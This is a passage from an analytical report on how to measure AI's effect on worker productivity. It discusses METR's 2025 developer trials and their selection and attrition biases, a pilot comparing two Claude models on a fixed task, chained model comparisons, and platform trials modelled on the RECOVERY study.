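The inequality depends on people knowing where AI helps, and METR's early trial suggests that they may not. Suppose the engineer in the first example believes that AI speeds up her pull requests, but each one actually takes 75 minutes with AI instead of 60. She moves 2 hours a day from documents to pull requests, and ends up with two documents and 4.8 pull requests. Her old work would take 9 hours with AI instead of 8, an uplift of −11%. Her new work takes 8 hours and would have taken 6.8 without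 AI, an uplift of −15%. By METR's formula, the value of her day falls by 23%, which is outside the supposed limits of −11% and −15%.

People may also use a slow tool because they want to learn it or expect it to improve, and Kwa adds that writing code with AI can be fun. METR also notes that there is no standard way to divide work into tasks. The two time-based measures are therefore safer to treat as limits on value when participants have had time to learn what AI does well and have a reason to care about the value of their output.

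A field trial's tasks determine which of these measures it comes closest to. METR thinks its developer trials probably used tasks between old and new, because developers proposed them when AI was already available but didn't know whether they would be allowed to use it. A team could measure uplift on old tasks by drawing them from records of work done before AI. To measure uplift on new tasks, it should sample what people are doing now. Running both kinds of trial would give a range for value, as long as the assumptions roughly hold.

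| Quantity | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Effect of one model snapshot | Whether to buy, release or restrict that model |
| Effect of whatever tools people have | How to set deadlines and staffing for the next few months |
| Effect compared with no AI | How to plan for AI's total effect on a field |
| Effect compared with last year's AI | Whether to pay for an upgrade |
| Effect compared with search and existing models | Whether a release would add to the risk of misuse |
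| Uplift on old tasks | How many people to assign to a fixed workload |
| Uplift in value | How much to invest in AI rather than in more staff |
| Uplift on new tasks | How to prepare for losing access to AI |

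## Repeating the same trial: the late-2025 study of developers

In August 2025, METR began repeating its early-2025 trial with newer tools and more people, to find out how AI's effect on developers was changing. As before, a random draw determined whether each task allowed AI. Ten people from the first trial returned and 47 new ones joined. They contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 projects.

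Developers earned $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial, and the new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including small and recently started ones. Both changes complicate any comparison between the two trials.

In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they didn't trust them.

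### The results

| Group | Change in completion time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither group's result shows that AI saved time. The two groups' estimates differ by only about one standard error, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

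The evidence that AI's effect changed is somewhat stronger. In the first trial, the 16 developers took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it. For the ten who returned for the later study, that ratio was 0.82, which is 31% lower. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 5% to 50%. However, if the six developers who did not return differed from the others, some of the drop comes from the change in the group.

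Intervals based on so few people also tend to be too narrow. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, simulated trials with 16 workers and found that 95% intervals from one common method contained the true effect only 91% of the time. With a more cautious method, the interval for METR's first trial ran from just below zero to +42%. That method would also widen the interval for the 31% drop, perhaps enough to include no change.

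The result for the returning developers also depends on how the tasks are averaged. METR's regression uses logarithms, so a given percentage change counts equally on a short task and a long one. The alternative is to compare total hours. Suppose AI lengthens a one-hour task to 1.2 hours and shortens a ten-hour task to 7. The logarithmic average is an 8% cut, but total hours fall by 25%, from 11 to 8.2. When Lijo analysed the returning developers' tasks both ways, he got −18% with logarithms and −25% for total hours. Either method is reasonable, but switching methods between trials could make AI look as if it had improved. Lijo also counts nine returning developers while METR counts ten, a difference that could affect the result in such a small group.

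People have misread the −18% in both directions. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged. METR's wording, a "speedup of -18%", could easily be read as a slowdown about as large as the first one. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned about posts that made the opposite error and presented the 18% as a proven productivity boost. METR's own belief that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 rests largely on conversations with participants. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a short summary of its recent work, said that the new data suggested "material acceleration" and, in the next sentence, that the method was now unreliable.

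### Developers who stayed away and tasks they held back

The main problem was that developers had become more reluctant to give up AI for half of their work, and some declined to take part. One participant from the first trial who was invited back was torn between wanting to help and wanting to use AI. Through this selection by person, the trial probably lost the developers who expected the most from AI.

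In their report on the first trial, Becker and colleagues had noted that heavy users of AI might decline to take part. During recruitment, nobody raised working without AI as an objection, but one developer said afterwards that they were unlikely to join a future round because they didn't want to give up AI on half of their tasks.

The pay cut makes the refusals harder to interpret. A developer who would work without AI for $150 an hour may refuse to do so for $50. METR believes, based on interviews and surveys, that rising expectations of AI mattered more than lower pay. Because both changed at once, recruitment figures can't separate their effects. METR could have tested its explanation by randomly offering some candidates the old rate and others the new one.

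Developers who did join could still keep tasks out of the trial, which is selection by task. When METR asked, between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Random assignment can't correct either kind of selection, because both happen before assignment. The comparison remains fair for the tasks developers submit, but those tasks become less and less like the rest of their work.

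Suppose a group of developers has 100 tasks, each of which would take 2 hours without AI. They withhold 40 from the trial, and the measured time saving on the other 60 is 6%, or 7.2 hours out of 120. The trial's result is 6% however much time AI would save on the withheld tasks, which would take 80 hours without it. If AI makes those tasks three times as fast, it saves 53.3 hours on them, and the overall saving is 60.5 hours out of 200, or about 30%. If AI saves only 12% on them, that is 9.6 hours, and the overall saving is about 8%.

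In general,

$$s = (1 - w)\,s_{\text{submitted}} + w\,s_{\text{withheld}},$$

where each $s$ is the share of time saved and $w$ is the withheld tasks' share of the hours that all the tasks would take without AI. The table shows the overall change in completion time for a trial that finds a 6% saving.

| What AI does to the withheld tasks | 10% of hours withheld | 40% of hours withheld |
|---|---|---|
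| Makes them three times as fast | −12% | −30% |
| Saves 12% of the time | −7% | −8% |
| Makes them take 20% longer | −3% | +4% |

METR's survey found that 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks, but it doesn't give the share of tasks withheld, so it doesn't determine which column applies. If 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of their tasks, only a tenth of all tasks would be missing.

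METR argues that the bias is limited because selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. But a minority of tasks can account for most of the hours if those tasks are long. If all 40 withheld tasks in the example took 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI, like the ones that developer avoided, they would make up 800 of the 920 hours of work by hand, and the overall saving would be 79%. However, a developer might never have spent 20 hours on such a task before AI, in which case the saving counts as uplift on new tasks, not old ones. METR's participants reported attempting different kinds of tasks once they had agents.

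### Problems after the random draw

Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they were randomly assigned to do it without AI. One finished none of their no-AI tasks. METR ranks this among the less severe problems. But unlike withholding tasks, losing them after assignment can make the two conditions differ, so the comparison may be wrong even for the tasks that remain.

Suppose each condition has ten tasks, and the developer forecasts 2 hours for every one. Without AI, eight tasks in each set would take the expected 2 hours and two would take 6, for an average of 2.8 hours. With AI, the average is 2.1 hours, a saving of 25%. If the developer gives up on the two hard tasks when AI isn't allowed, the average for that condition drops to 2.0 hours, and AI appears to make the work 5% slower. METR's adjustment for forecasts can't correct this, because the developer didn't foresee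 which tasks would be hard. The adjustment would help if developers dropped tasks they already expected to be long.

In the first trial, this kind of loss was about equal in the two conditions. Becker and colleagues counted seven unfinished tasks with AI disallowed and six with AI allowed. Developers deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task proved too hard, and said the AI condition wasn't the reason. Researchers can quickly check for uneven loss in any trial while it is still running by comparing completion rates in the two conditions.

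Agents also made it harder to measure time. Some developers told METR that they struggled to report how long a task took because they worked on something unrelated while the agent was busy. For example, a developer might start agents on two tasks at nine o'clock, switch between them, and finish both at eleven. If she records two hours for each, the data contain four hours of work that took her two, and AI looks half as effective as it was. If she records only the time she spent typing prompts and forgets the time she spent reading the output, AI looks more effective than it was. The error could be in either direction, and it will probably grow as people run more agents at once.

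METR used screen recordings to check self-reported times in the first trial, but recordings are less helpful when someone works on several tasks at once, because researchers still have to divide each hour of video among the tasks. They would need to measure the developer's attention to each task, or stop timing individual tasks and measure how much a person finishes in a day.

The finished work also wasn't always equivalent. Developers reported that the quality of their code and the amount of tests and documentation they wrote differed depending on whether they could use AI. The time comparison understates the benefit of AI if developers used it to write extra tests, and overstates the benefit if they accepted worse code, which somebody may have to fix later.

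Lijo recommends having independent reviewers check the finished work without knowing whether AI was allowed, and then calculating how much time an error must take up to cancel the time saved. For example, if AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. A trial that measures only time on the task can't show whether that is the case. The first trial had a rough substitute, the time developers spent on changes after review. This averaged about 15 minutes with AI allowed and 9 without, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

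### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR concluded that AI probably saved these developers at least as much time as the trial estimated. This assumes that AI saves at least as much time on the tasks developers withheld as on the ones they submitted. Developers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help, but participants in the first trial had also expected AI to speed them up, and it slowed them down.

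Developers can misjudge the average effect of AI and still rank tasks correctly, so that failure doesn't settle whether METR's claim is right. A developer might expect AI to save 20% of her time on one task and 50% on another, when it actually slows the first by 10% and saves 20% on the second. She is far too optimistic about both, but she would still withhold the task where AI helps more. METR's claim depends on this ranking, so the test is whether AI saved more time on tasks where developers had predicted a larger gain.

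METR published its data, and TFD (2026), an independent blogger, used it to carry out such a test in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD first applied what appears to be METR's own regression to all the tasks and found a 6% saving. Weighting METR's two estimates by their precision gives the same figure, with a 95% interval from about −16% to +5%.

TFD then separated the tasks for which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour. AI saved 12% of the time on those tasks and 5% on the others. This is weak evidence that developers could tell where AI helps. TFD reports no uncertainty for either figure. The researchers chose the one-hour threshold by experimenting with the data, preferring one that produced a large difference, after a first attempt using the raw predictions gave odd results. Long tasks are also more likely to meet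 the threshold, so AI may simply have helped more with long tasks. A task that would take 50 minutes by hand can't qualify however much AI speeds it up, while a six-hour task qualifies if the developer expects to save a sixth of the time.

To estimate how the saving varied between developers, TFD used a model that gives each developer a separate effect but pulls it towards the group's average, because an estimate from a handful of tasks is mostly noise. The average saving in this model was 7%, and the largest for any developer was 25%.

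Finally, TFD examines how much selection could matter. It assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing, that AI's effect on the missing tasks is larger by 7 points (the gap between 12% and 5%), and that the missing developers resemble the one with the largest gain. Under these assumptions, the saving is 20%. TFD uses values chosen to favour a large effect and does not offer the 20% as a best guess.

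The true effect could also be larger than the calculation suggests. The calculation extrapolates from tasks that developers were willing to submit, and they may save far more on the tasks they withhold than the most they saved on those they submitted. The developer who avoided submitting 20-hour tasks described a 90% saving, more than three times the largest effect that TFD estimated for anyone in the trial. The assumption that half the tasks are missing is also a guess, since METR's survey didn't measure the share withheld.

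METR is probably right about the direction of the selection bias. By late 2025, many developers had used agents extensively, and someone who refuses to do a task by hand has at least a strong opinion about that task. TFD's split is also consistent with this. But experience didn't correct the developers' beliefs in the first trial, so their confidence is only weak evidence.

However, METR's claim does not mean that AI saved the returning developers at least 18% of their time. The 18% estimate is uncertain, and its interval extends to a 9% slowdown, so a sceptic could accept that selection hides some of AI's benefit and still believe that AI saved no time on the tasks in the trial. Misreported hours and lower-quality work could also have made the estimate too favourable to AI, and the argument about selection does not rule out either problem.

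### What bounds on the missing data could recover

When some results are missing, researchers can calculate the highest and lowest estimates that the missing cases would allow. This works well when they know how many cases are missing and the possible values are limited. In the first trial, 27 tasks had not gone through review by the end, so the time needed for changes after review was unknown. Becker and colleagues assumed an hour for each of these tasks in one condition and no time in the other, and then the reverse. An hour is well above the average of 9 to 15 minutes, but the estimated slowdown ranged only from 14% to 23%.

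This approach suits the abandoned tasks in the repeat, because developers submitted each task and forecast its length before the draw decided whether they could use AI. Suppose they finish 95 of 100 tasks when AI is allowed and 80 of 100 when it isn't, and assume that any task they would finish without AI, they would also finish with it. Then about 15 of the 95 are tasks they would have abandoned without AI. The researchers can't identify those 15, but they can remove the 15 longest tasks from the AI group and compare the rest with the other group, then repeat the comparison with the 15 shortest removed instead. Chance aside, the true effect lies between the two results. This effect covers only tasks that developers would finish either way, so it still leaves out those they would do only with AI.

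Withheld tasks are harder to account for, because nobody recorded how many there were or how long they would have taken. AI can't save more than 100% of the time on a task. If we also assume that it never slows anyone down, a 6% saving on submitted tasks implies an overall saving between 5% and 15% when 10% of the hours are missing, and between 4% and 44% when 40% are missing. These ranges don't include the uncertainty in the 6%. The first trial gives good reason to doubt that AI never slows anyone down, and without that assumption there is no firm lower limit. For developers who never joined, researchers would also have to guess how much work they do and how they use AI.

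A repeat could narrow these ranges cheaply by asking developers to log every task they hold back and forecast how long it would take by hand. That would replace the guess about $w$ with an estimate. Researchers could then pick a few of the logged tasks at random and pay much more for permission to include them in the draw. If AI made such tasks three times as fast, about ten would be enough to detect the effect with 80% power, assuming their times vary as much as those in the first trial. But if the tasks resembled the 20-hour example, doing five of the ten by hand would take 100 hours, and some developers would probably refuse at any reasonable price.

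Bounds can't show how often AI helps, even in a trial with no missing data. Each task is timed either with AI or without it, so a modest average saving could come from small gains everywhere or from large gains on some tasks and losses on others. For METR's first trial, Lijo calculated that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

In July 2026, METR (2026) still considered it very difficult to estimate accurately how much more productive researchers are with AI than without it. It has since piloted a design in which every participant has AI and only the model is assigned at random (METR, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026).

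## Trials that do not ask people to work without AI

In the February 2026 report on its second trial, METR listed six ways to continue studying AI's effect on developers. Three are experiments. The other three use work records and transcripts, questionnaires, or tests of agents working alone, and do not randomly assign people or tasks.

### Redesigns that keep a group without AI

Each of the three experiments would reduce a fault of the second trial, but each still needs somebody to work without AI.

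| Redesign | What it improves | What it leaves or makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive sessions, possibly at higher pay | More people agree to take part and follow the rules | Long tasks don't fit, and each hour may cost more |
| One fixed task for everyone | Developers can't withhold tasks | The task may not resemble their ordinary work |
| Assignment by person, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing | Developers have less reason to withhold particular tasks | More people refuse, and the trial has less power |

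Short sessions should help because giving up AI for a day is much easier than giving it up for half of your work over several months. Researchers can also watch a session, so they would notice if someone abandoned a task or worked on something else while an agent was running. But the 20-hour tasks that some developers avoided submitting won't fit into a day, so we would still learn little about the work on which people say AI helps most.

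Using a fixed task removes the noise caused by differences in difficulty between tasks. But METR would give up the feature it considered new in its first trial, that developers chose their own work. The result would also be open to the objection that Becker and colleagues raised against the Copilot trial.

Assignment by person has less power because some developers are faster than others. If each developer does some tasks with AI and some without, a fast developer lowers both averages and the difference largely cancels out. If she does all her tasks in one condition, her speed looks like an effect of AI. For $n$ developers with $m$ tasks each, half in each condition, the standard errors are roughly

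$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{by task}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{nm}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{by person}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/m}{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of log times within a developer's tasks and $\tau$ is the spread between developers. METR's second trial had 57 developers with about 14 tasks each. If $\sigma$ is 0.62, as in the first trial, and $\tau$ is 0.3 (an assumption), the standard error is 0.044 with assignment by task and 0.091 with assignment by person. The trial would need more than four times as many developers to make up the difference, at a time when METR was already struggling to recruit them.

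### Paying people to lose access for a month

In a 2026 survey, METR asked 349 technical workers how much a month's access to their AI tools was worth to them. The median answer was 29% of salary. METR considers this weak evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the salaries from each person's employer and location, and some respondents valued a month's access at more than their entire estimated pay. Employees are also the wrong people to ask, since most of the value of their extra output goes to the employer.

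To get better answers, METR suggests taking access away for a month with some probability. In economists' standard procedure for this, each person names the lowest payment they would accept, and the researchers then draw an amount at random. If the drawn amount is higher than the named payment, the person receives the drawn amount and loses access. Otherwise nothing changes. Someone whose true minimum is $3,000 gains nothing by naming $5,000, because she would miss out if the draw were $4,000. Naming $1,000 is also a mistake, because she might lose access for $2,000.

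METR proposed the lottery as an improvement to a survey question, but it would also work as a field trial. Among people who named the same price, chance alone decides who loses access, so the researchers could compare what those who lose it and those who keep it produce that month. People who name very high prices would almost never lose access, so they would still be missing from the result. But the researchers would know how many of them there were, whereas METR didn't know how many developers stayed away from its second trial.

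The payments would be large but not impossible. For someone earning $12,500 a month, 29% is about $3,600, so withdrawing access from 50 such people would cost at least $180,000. Employers might ask for much more. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep leading coding agents for three months, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article in the Russian technology press. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. By October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using agents worth about $2,400 a day at list prices. The survey answers were hypothetical, but a company that believed them would be unlikely to agree to withdraw access for a study.

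Ordinary users are easier to persuade to give up AI. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad* describes an experiment in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. The researchers randomly assigned them to stop for either 14 days or one. More than 84% said they used AI mainly for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and recorded violations, and 81% of those who finished the 14-day condition complied. Unexpectedly, more of the 14-day group completed the final survey (85.9%) than of the one-day group (74.3%).

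The experiment was about loneliness and social contact, so it doesn't show how much work people got done. It found no detectable change in daily working time. Participants said they asked other people for help with tasks they used to give to AI. This would be a problem in a workplace trial, because the colleague may well use AI to answer. A month's ban also lets people postpone the tasks AI does best until they have it back. The month without AI would then look less productive, even though some of the work was only postponed.

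### METR's pilot with two models

In a pilot published on 30 November 2026, METR randomly assigned every participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples for a particular purpose. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud wrote up the pilot as a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its research posts.

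People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 (8 ÷ 4.4). This is a 45% reduction in completion time compared with using Opus 4.6, not compared with working without AI.

Nobody has to work without AI in this design, which removes the main reason developers gave for refusing to take part or holding back tasks. Some participants will still get the older model, and they may mind this more as the gap between models grows. But they lose little if the researchers supply the task. In METR's earlier trials, a developer assigned to work without AI fell behind on her own project.

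Researchers comparing two models can also hide which one a participant has, by using the same program for both and removing the model's name. No trial can hide whether someone has AI at all. Hiding the model matters because people who expect a tool to help may try harder with it, or rely on it too much, as the developers in METR's first trial seem to have done. Removing the name won't always work, since experienced users may recognise a model by how it writes or how often it fails.

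The trial can also be small when two models differ as much as these did. It would need to be bigger if they differed by much less, as models released a few weeks apart might.

### What the 1.8 leaves open

The pilot's ratio of 0.55 is compatible with almost any effect of AI compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 cuts completion times on this task by 20%, Fable 5 cuts them by 56%, because 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44. If Opus 4.6 increases completion times by 19%, as early-2025 tools did in METR's first trial, Fable 5 still cuts them by 35%.

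The 1.8 also comes from a single task. Adding participants makes the estimate for that task more precise, but the confidence interval still can't include variation between tasks. Speeding up a script probably suits AI well, because an agent can run the script, check how long it took and try again, but much of research has no comparable score. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded in 79% of cases when asked to monitor training runs, but in only 25% when writing code for the systems that run and serve models. These are success rates, not speed-ups, but differences this large within one company make it unlikely that a new model would help equally with every task.

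A fixed task also does not match any of the three measures of uplift that METR (2026) distinguishes, because all three cover a whole day's work. To estimate any of them from fixed tasks, researchers would need to use several tasks and know what share of working time each represents.

Counting active human time has a similar gap, because it leaves out the time and money the agents use. It still suits work with agents better than the self-reported hours in METR's second trial, because a person can be away while the agent works. In March 2026, METR (2026) ran a game in which three people pretended to have far more capable models. One recurring theme was keeping the agents busy overnight, when they might do work that would take a person 200 hours. A model could thus save a researcher several hours by running longer and costing more. At OpenAI's $2,400 a day, the agents already cost about four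 times as much as a researcher on $150,000 a year. A trial should therefore also record elapsed time and spending on the models, or give both groups the same budget.

### Why the end point matters

The 1.8-fold speed-up is for reaching the level of performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight hours. Fable 5 users might be 1.8 times as fast throughout, or they might find a few good changes early on that put them 3.6 hours ahead, then progress at the same pace as the others. Both patterns fit the pilot's headline result, but they would give very different speed-ups at other end points.

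| Time the Opus 4.6 group takes to reach a given level | Speed-up if Fable 5 is always 1.8 times as fast | Speed-up if Fable 5 is always 3.6 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 8 hours | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 16 hours | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 40 hours | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The speed-up could also grow with the end point. If the older model gets stuck at a level that the newer one passes easily, people using the older model may never catch up, and the speed-up would have no finite value.

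Most optimisation tasks get harder as they go on, and this makes the crossing point difficult to measure precisely. Let $f(t)$ be the average performance of Fable 5 users after $t$ hours, and $t^*$ the time at which it equals the other group's eight-hour performance. An error of $\delta$ in the performance comparison moves the crossing point by about

$$\Delta t^* \approx \frac{\delta}{f'(t^*)},$$

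where $f'(t^*)$ is how fast Fable 5 users are still improving at that moment. If they are cutting the script's runtime by 5 percentage points an hour, an error of 2 points moves the crossing by 0.4 hours, and the speed-up could be anything from 1.7 to 2.0. If they are cutting only 2 points an hour, the same error moves it by a full hour, and the range is 1.5 to 2.4.

Researchers can deal with much of this by choosing the end point before the trial, saving each participant's script at regular intervals, and publishing the speed-up at several levels of performance. They should also report how much faster each group's script was after eight hours. That comparison doesn't measure hours saved, but it stays stable when progress slows.

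### Chaining comparisons

A two-model trial goes out of date when the next model appears, but researchers can link its result to that of a later trial. If Fable 5 is 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 in one trial, and a future model is 1.5 times as fast as Fable 5 in the next, the future model should be 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7 times as fast as Opus 4.6. Each trial needs only the newest model and its predecessor, so nobody has to work with a tool that is several years old.

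Some of the work also carries over from one trial to the next. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes several experiments in which engineers attempt a periodically renewed set of tasks with different models, and predicts savings from running them together. Preparing a good task is expensive, but researchers can reuse it in every trial in a chain as long as the participants are new and the solutions stay private.

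The uncertainty grows with each link. On the log scale, the effects add up, and if the trials are independent, their standard errors combine by squaring, adding and taking the root:

$$\ln R_{\text{total}} = \sum_i \ln R_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sum_i \mathrm{SE}_i^2}.$$

Four links, each with a standard error of 0.15, have a combined standard error of √(4 × 0.15²) = 0.30. The table assumes that every new model is 1.5 times as fast as the one before.

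| Links | Total speed-up | Standard error (log scale) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.21 | 1.5 to 3.4 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 0.30 | 2.8 to 9.1 |
| 8 | 25.6 | 0.42 | 11 to 59 |

After four links, the models have clearly improved, but the upper end of the interval is more than three times the lower end. That might be enough to show that progress is continuing, but the interval is too wide to be much use for setting a staffing level.

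Errors that all go in the same direction are worse than chance errors, which partly cancel. If each trial overstates the speed-up by 10%, a chain of four overstates it by 46% and a chain of eight more than doubles it. This could easily happen if researchers keep choosing tasks with automatic scores and AI companies keep training their models on such tasks. The intervals in the table would not reflect these errors.

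### When the links don't fit together

Medical researchers do a similar calculation when two drugs have each been tested against a placebo but not against each other. They estimate the difference between the drugs from the two trials, assuming that each drug would have had the same relative effect on the other trial's patients. Statisticians call this assumption transitivity. It fails if, for example, one trial enrolled much sicker patients and the drug it tested works better in severe cases.

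For AI trials, the equivalent assumption is that each speed-up would have been the same with the other trial's participants and tasks. For example, the first trial might use script optimisation and the second technical writing. On optimisation, people work 1.8 times as fast with the second model as with the first, but only 1.1 times as fast with the third as with the second, because little remains to optimise. On writing, the same two speed-ups are 1.1 and 1.5. The true speed-up from the first model to the third is therefore 1.98 for optimisation and 1.65 for writing. The chain multiplies the 1.8 from optimisation by the 1.5 from writing and gives 2.7, which is too high for both tasks.

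Using the same task throughout avoids that error, but the end point can still shift. The pilot measured the time to reach Opus 4.6's eight-hour performance. A second trial of the same kind would measure the time to reach Fable 5's eight-hour performance, which is a harder target. With a ratio of 1.5, the future model reaches Fable 5's mark in 5.3 hours. If the ratios are the same at every level of performance, it reaches Opus 4.6's old mark in about 2.9 hours, and the total of 2.7 is right. If each model is instead ahead of the last by the same number of hours at every level, it reaches the old mark after 1.7 hours, and the total is 4.6. Researchers who save the scripts from every trial can look up when the new group passed the old mark instead of guessing.

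The model that links the two trials must also be the same in both. Fable 5 would be the new model in one trial and the old model in the next, perhaps a year later. By then, its users would have had more practice and the program around it would have changed. Using a fixed snapshot keeps the model itself the same but doesn't prevent these other changes.

An occasional trial could check the chain by directly comparing models two links apart, using the newest model, its predecessor and the one before that. Small trials will detect only large discrepancies, however. If the chain gives 2.7 and the direct comparison gives 2.0, and each of the three estimates has a standard error of 0.15 on the log scale, the results differ by only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

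Comparisons between models can't show how AI compares with working without it unless at least one linked comparison includes people who have no AI. METR's first trial is a poor choice for that comparison because the developers in it used early-2025 tools on their own projects. A better choice would be a group that does the fixed task without AI in a single well-paid session. Thirty people working for eight hours at $450 an hour would cost $108,000.

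The pilot's way of measuring would keep the cost of a group working without AI from rising as models improve. People in that group can stop after eight hours, however far they have got, and the researchers then check when the AI users passed the same point. But if the AI users passed it after ten minutes, the trial would show a 48-fold speed-up on the easiest part of the task and give little indication of how much AI helps with the rest.

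## Trials that keep running as new models arrive

Each trial in a chain of two-model trials needs its own protocol, approval and participants. Medical researchers avoid much of this repetition by running platform trials. *Platform trials* (Mahar, Webb and colleagues, 2025) defines these as randomised trials that compare at least one treatment with a control and can add or remove treatments under rules written in advance. By July 2022, researchers had registered 127 platform trials with a total of 823 arms, or groups of participants who get the same treatment.

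Without a platform, each treatment needs a separate trial, and these trials duplicate infrastructure and compete for the same patients, as Ferreyro, Patino and Ferreira (2026) point out in *Adaptive platform trials*. A platform trial has one core protocol for the aims, outcomes and decision rules, with the details of each treatment in an appendix. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* recommends leaving the core unchanged if possible. Researchers generally still have to submit a substantial amendment for each new arm, even if the original protocol included plans to add arms, according to *The use of complex clinical trials*, a review of how regulators handle such designs.

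### How RECOVERY worked

RECOVERY is a British platform trial that began in March 2020 to find treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. Patients in its five original arms received either usual care alone or usual care plus one of four drugs, including hydroxychloroquine and the steroid dexamethasone. The researchers planned the trial in two days and enrolled the first patient after nine days, according to *Benefit assessment of digital health applications*, a German article that cites RECOVERY as proof that good trials can be quick.

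*Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that recruitment began on 19 March and that the researchers had randomly assigned 11,303 patients by 8 June. On 16 June, 89 days after recruitment began, they announced that dexamethasone reduced deaths, based on a comparison of 6,425 patients.

The design required very little work from busy hospitals. In *Large simple randomized controlled trials*, Buccheri, James and colleagues (2025) describe a 20-minute training course for staff and a one-page form. Staff completed the form when a patient joined and again after 28 days, or earlier if the patient died or went home. The main outcome was death within 28 days, which the researchers could check in national health records. These records also supplied most of the other data they needed.

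*Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* (Glasziou, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) reports that RECOVERY had 47,289 patients, opened 14 arms and closed 10, and cost about $2.8 million, or about $59 per patient. REMAP-CAP, a platform trial in intensive care units, cost about $50 million for 9,742 patients, or $5,100 each. The trial teams supplied these costs, which may not cover the same things, but a shared protocol doesn't guarantee a cheap trial. RECOVERY could rely on staff and records that the health service already paid for.

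Recruitment also limited the speed of the RECOVERY trial, which enrolled about 15% of British patients in hospital with COVID-19. Glasziou and colleagues cite an estimate that enrolling 50% would have produced the first results two months earlier, with the same total number of patients.

### The same procedure for AI tools

To apply this to AI assistance, researchers would recruit a standing panel of people who agree to contribute tasks for a year or more. A review board would approve one protocol covering a class of tools, such as coding agents from major providers. The researchers would randomly assign each task, or each week of a person's work, to one of the tools currently in the trial. When a provider released a new model, they would add it as an arm, run it alongside the existing tools for a fixed period, and then drop the oldest tool. They would write the analysis code once and rerun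 it after every release.

This would eliminate most of the design and recruitment time, but the panel would still have to complete enough tasks. Suppose 60 developers each complete four two-hour tasks a month, split equally between two tools, and their times vary as much as in METR's first trial. After one month, the 240 tasks would be enough to detect a 20% difference in completion time with 80% power. Detecting a 10% difference would take four and a half months. Since early 2024, the median model to top Epoch AI's index has stayed there for about seven weeks, and in that time the panel could detect a difference of about 16%. Paying the developers $50 an hour would cost $24,000 a month.

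Testing several releases together takes fewer tasks, because they can share a comparison group. Three separate trials, each designed to detect a 20% difference, would need 720 tasks. A platform with three new tools and one shared reference tool would need 480.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If researchers tested seven releases in a year at the usual 5% significance level and none made a difference, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one appeared to. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists multiple comparisons among the open problems of platform trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a 0.5% level for new causal claims, which would reduce the chance to about 3% but require 70% more tasks per comparison.

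The panel itself would change as members gained experience with AI and those who disliked the study left. Researchers could replace a quarter of the panel every three months and compare newcomers with long-standing members who had the same tool. A large difference would be a sign that the panel no longer represented other workers.

No published trial of AI tools for everyday work seems to have kept running as new models arrived. The closest proposal comes from medicine. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) suggests adding new versions of a model as trial arms and retiring old ones. Its framework is meant for models that calculate risks, such as a patient's risk of sepsis, and the paper considers it necessary but insufficient for LLMs. An LLM can answer the same question differently each time, which makes it hard to specify what treatment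 participants receive.

In *Adapting and Evaluating an AI-Based Chatbot Through Patient and Stakeholder Engagement*, Ma, Achiche and colleagues (2024) describe their study of MARVIN, a family of health chatbots, as an adaptive platform trial. They plan a separate sub-study for each group of patients or professionals. The sub-studies share a protocol and can start at different times, but they have no control groups. They measure whether people find a chatbot usable and acceptable, not how much better people do with it than with an alternative.

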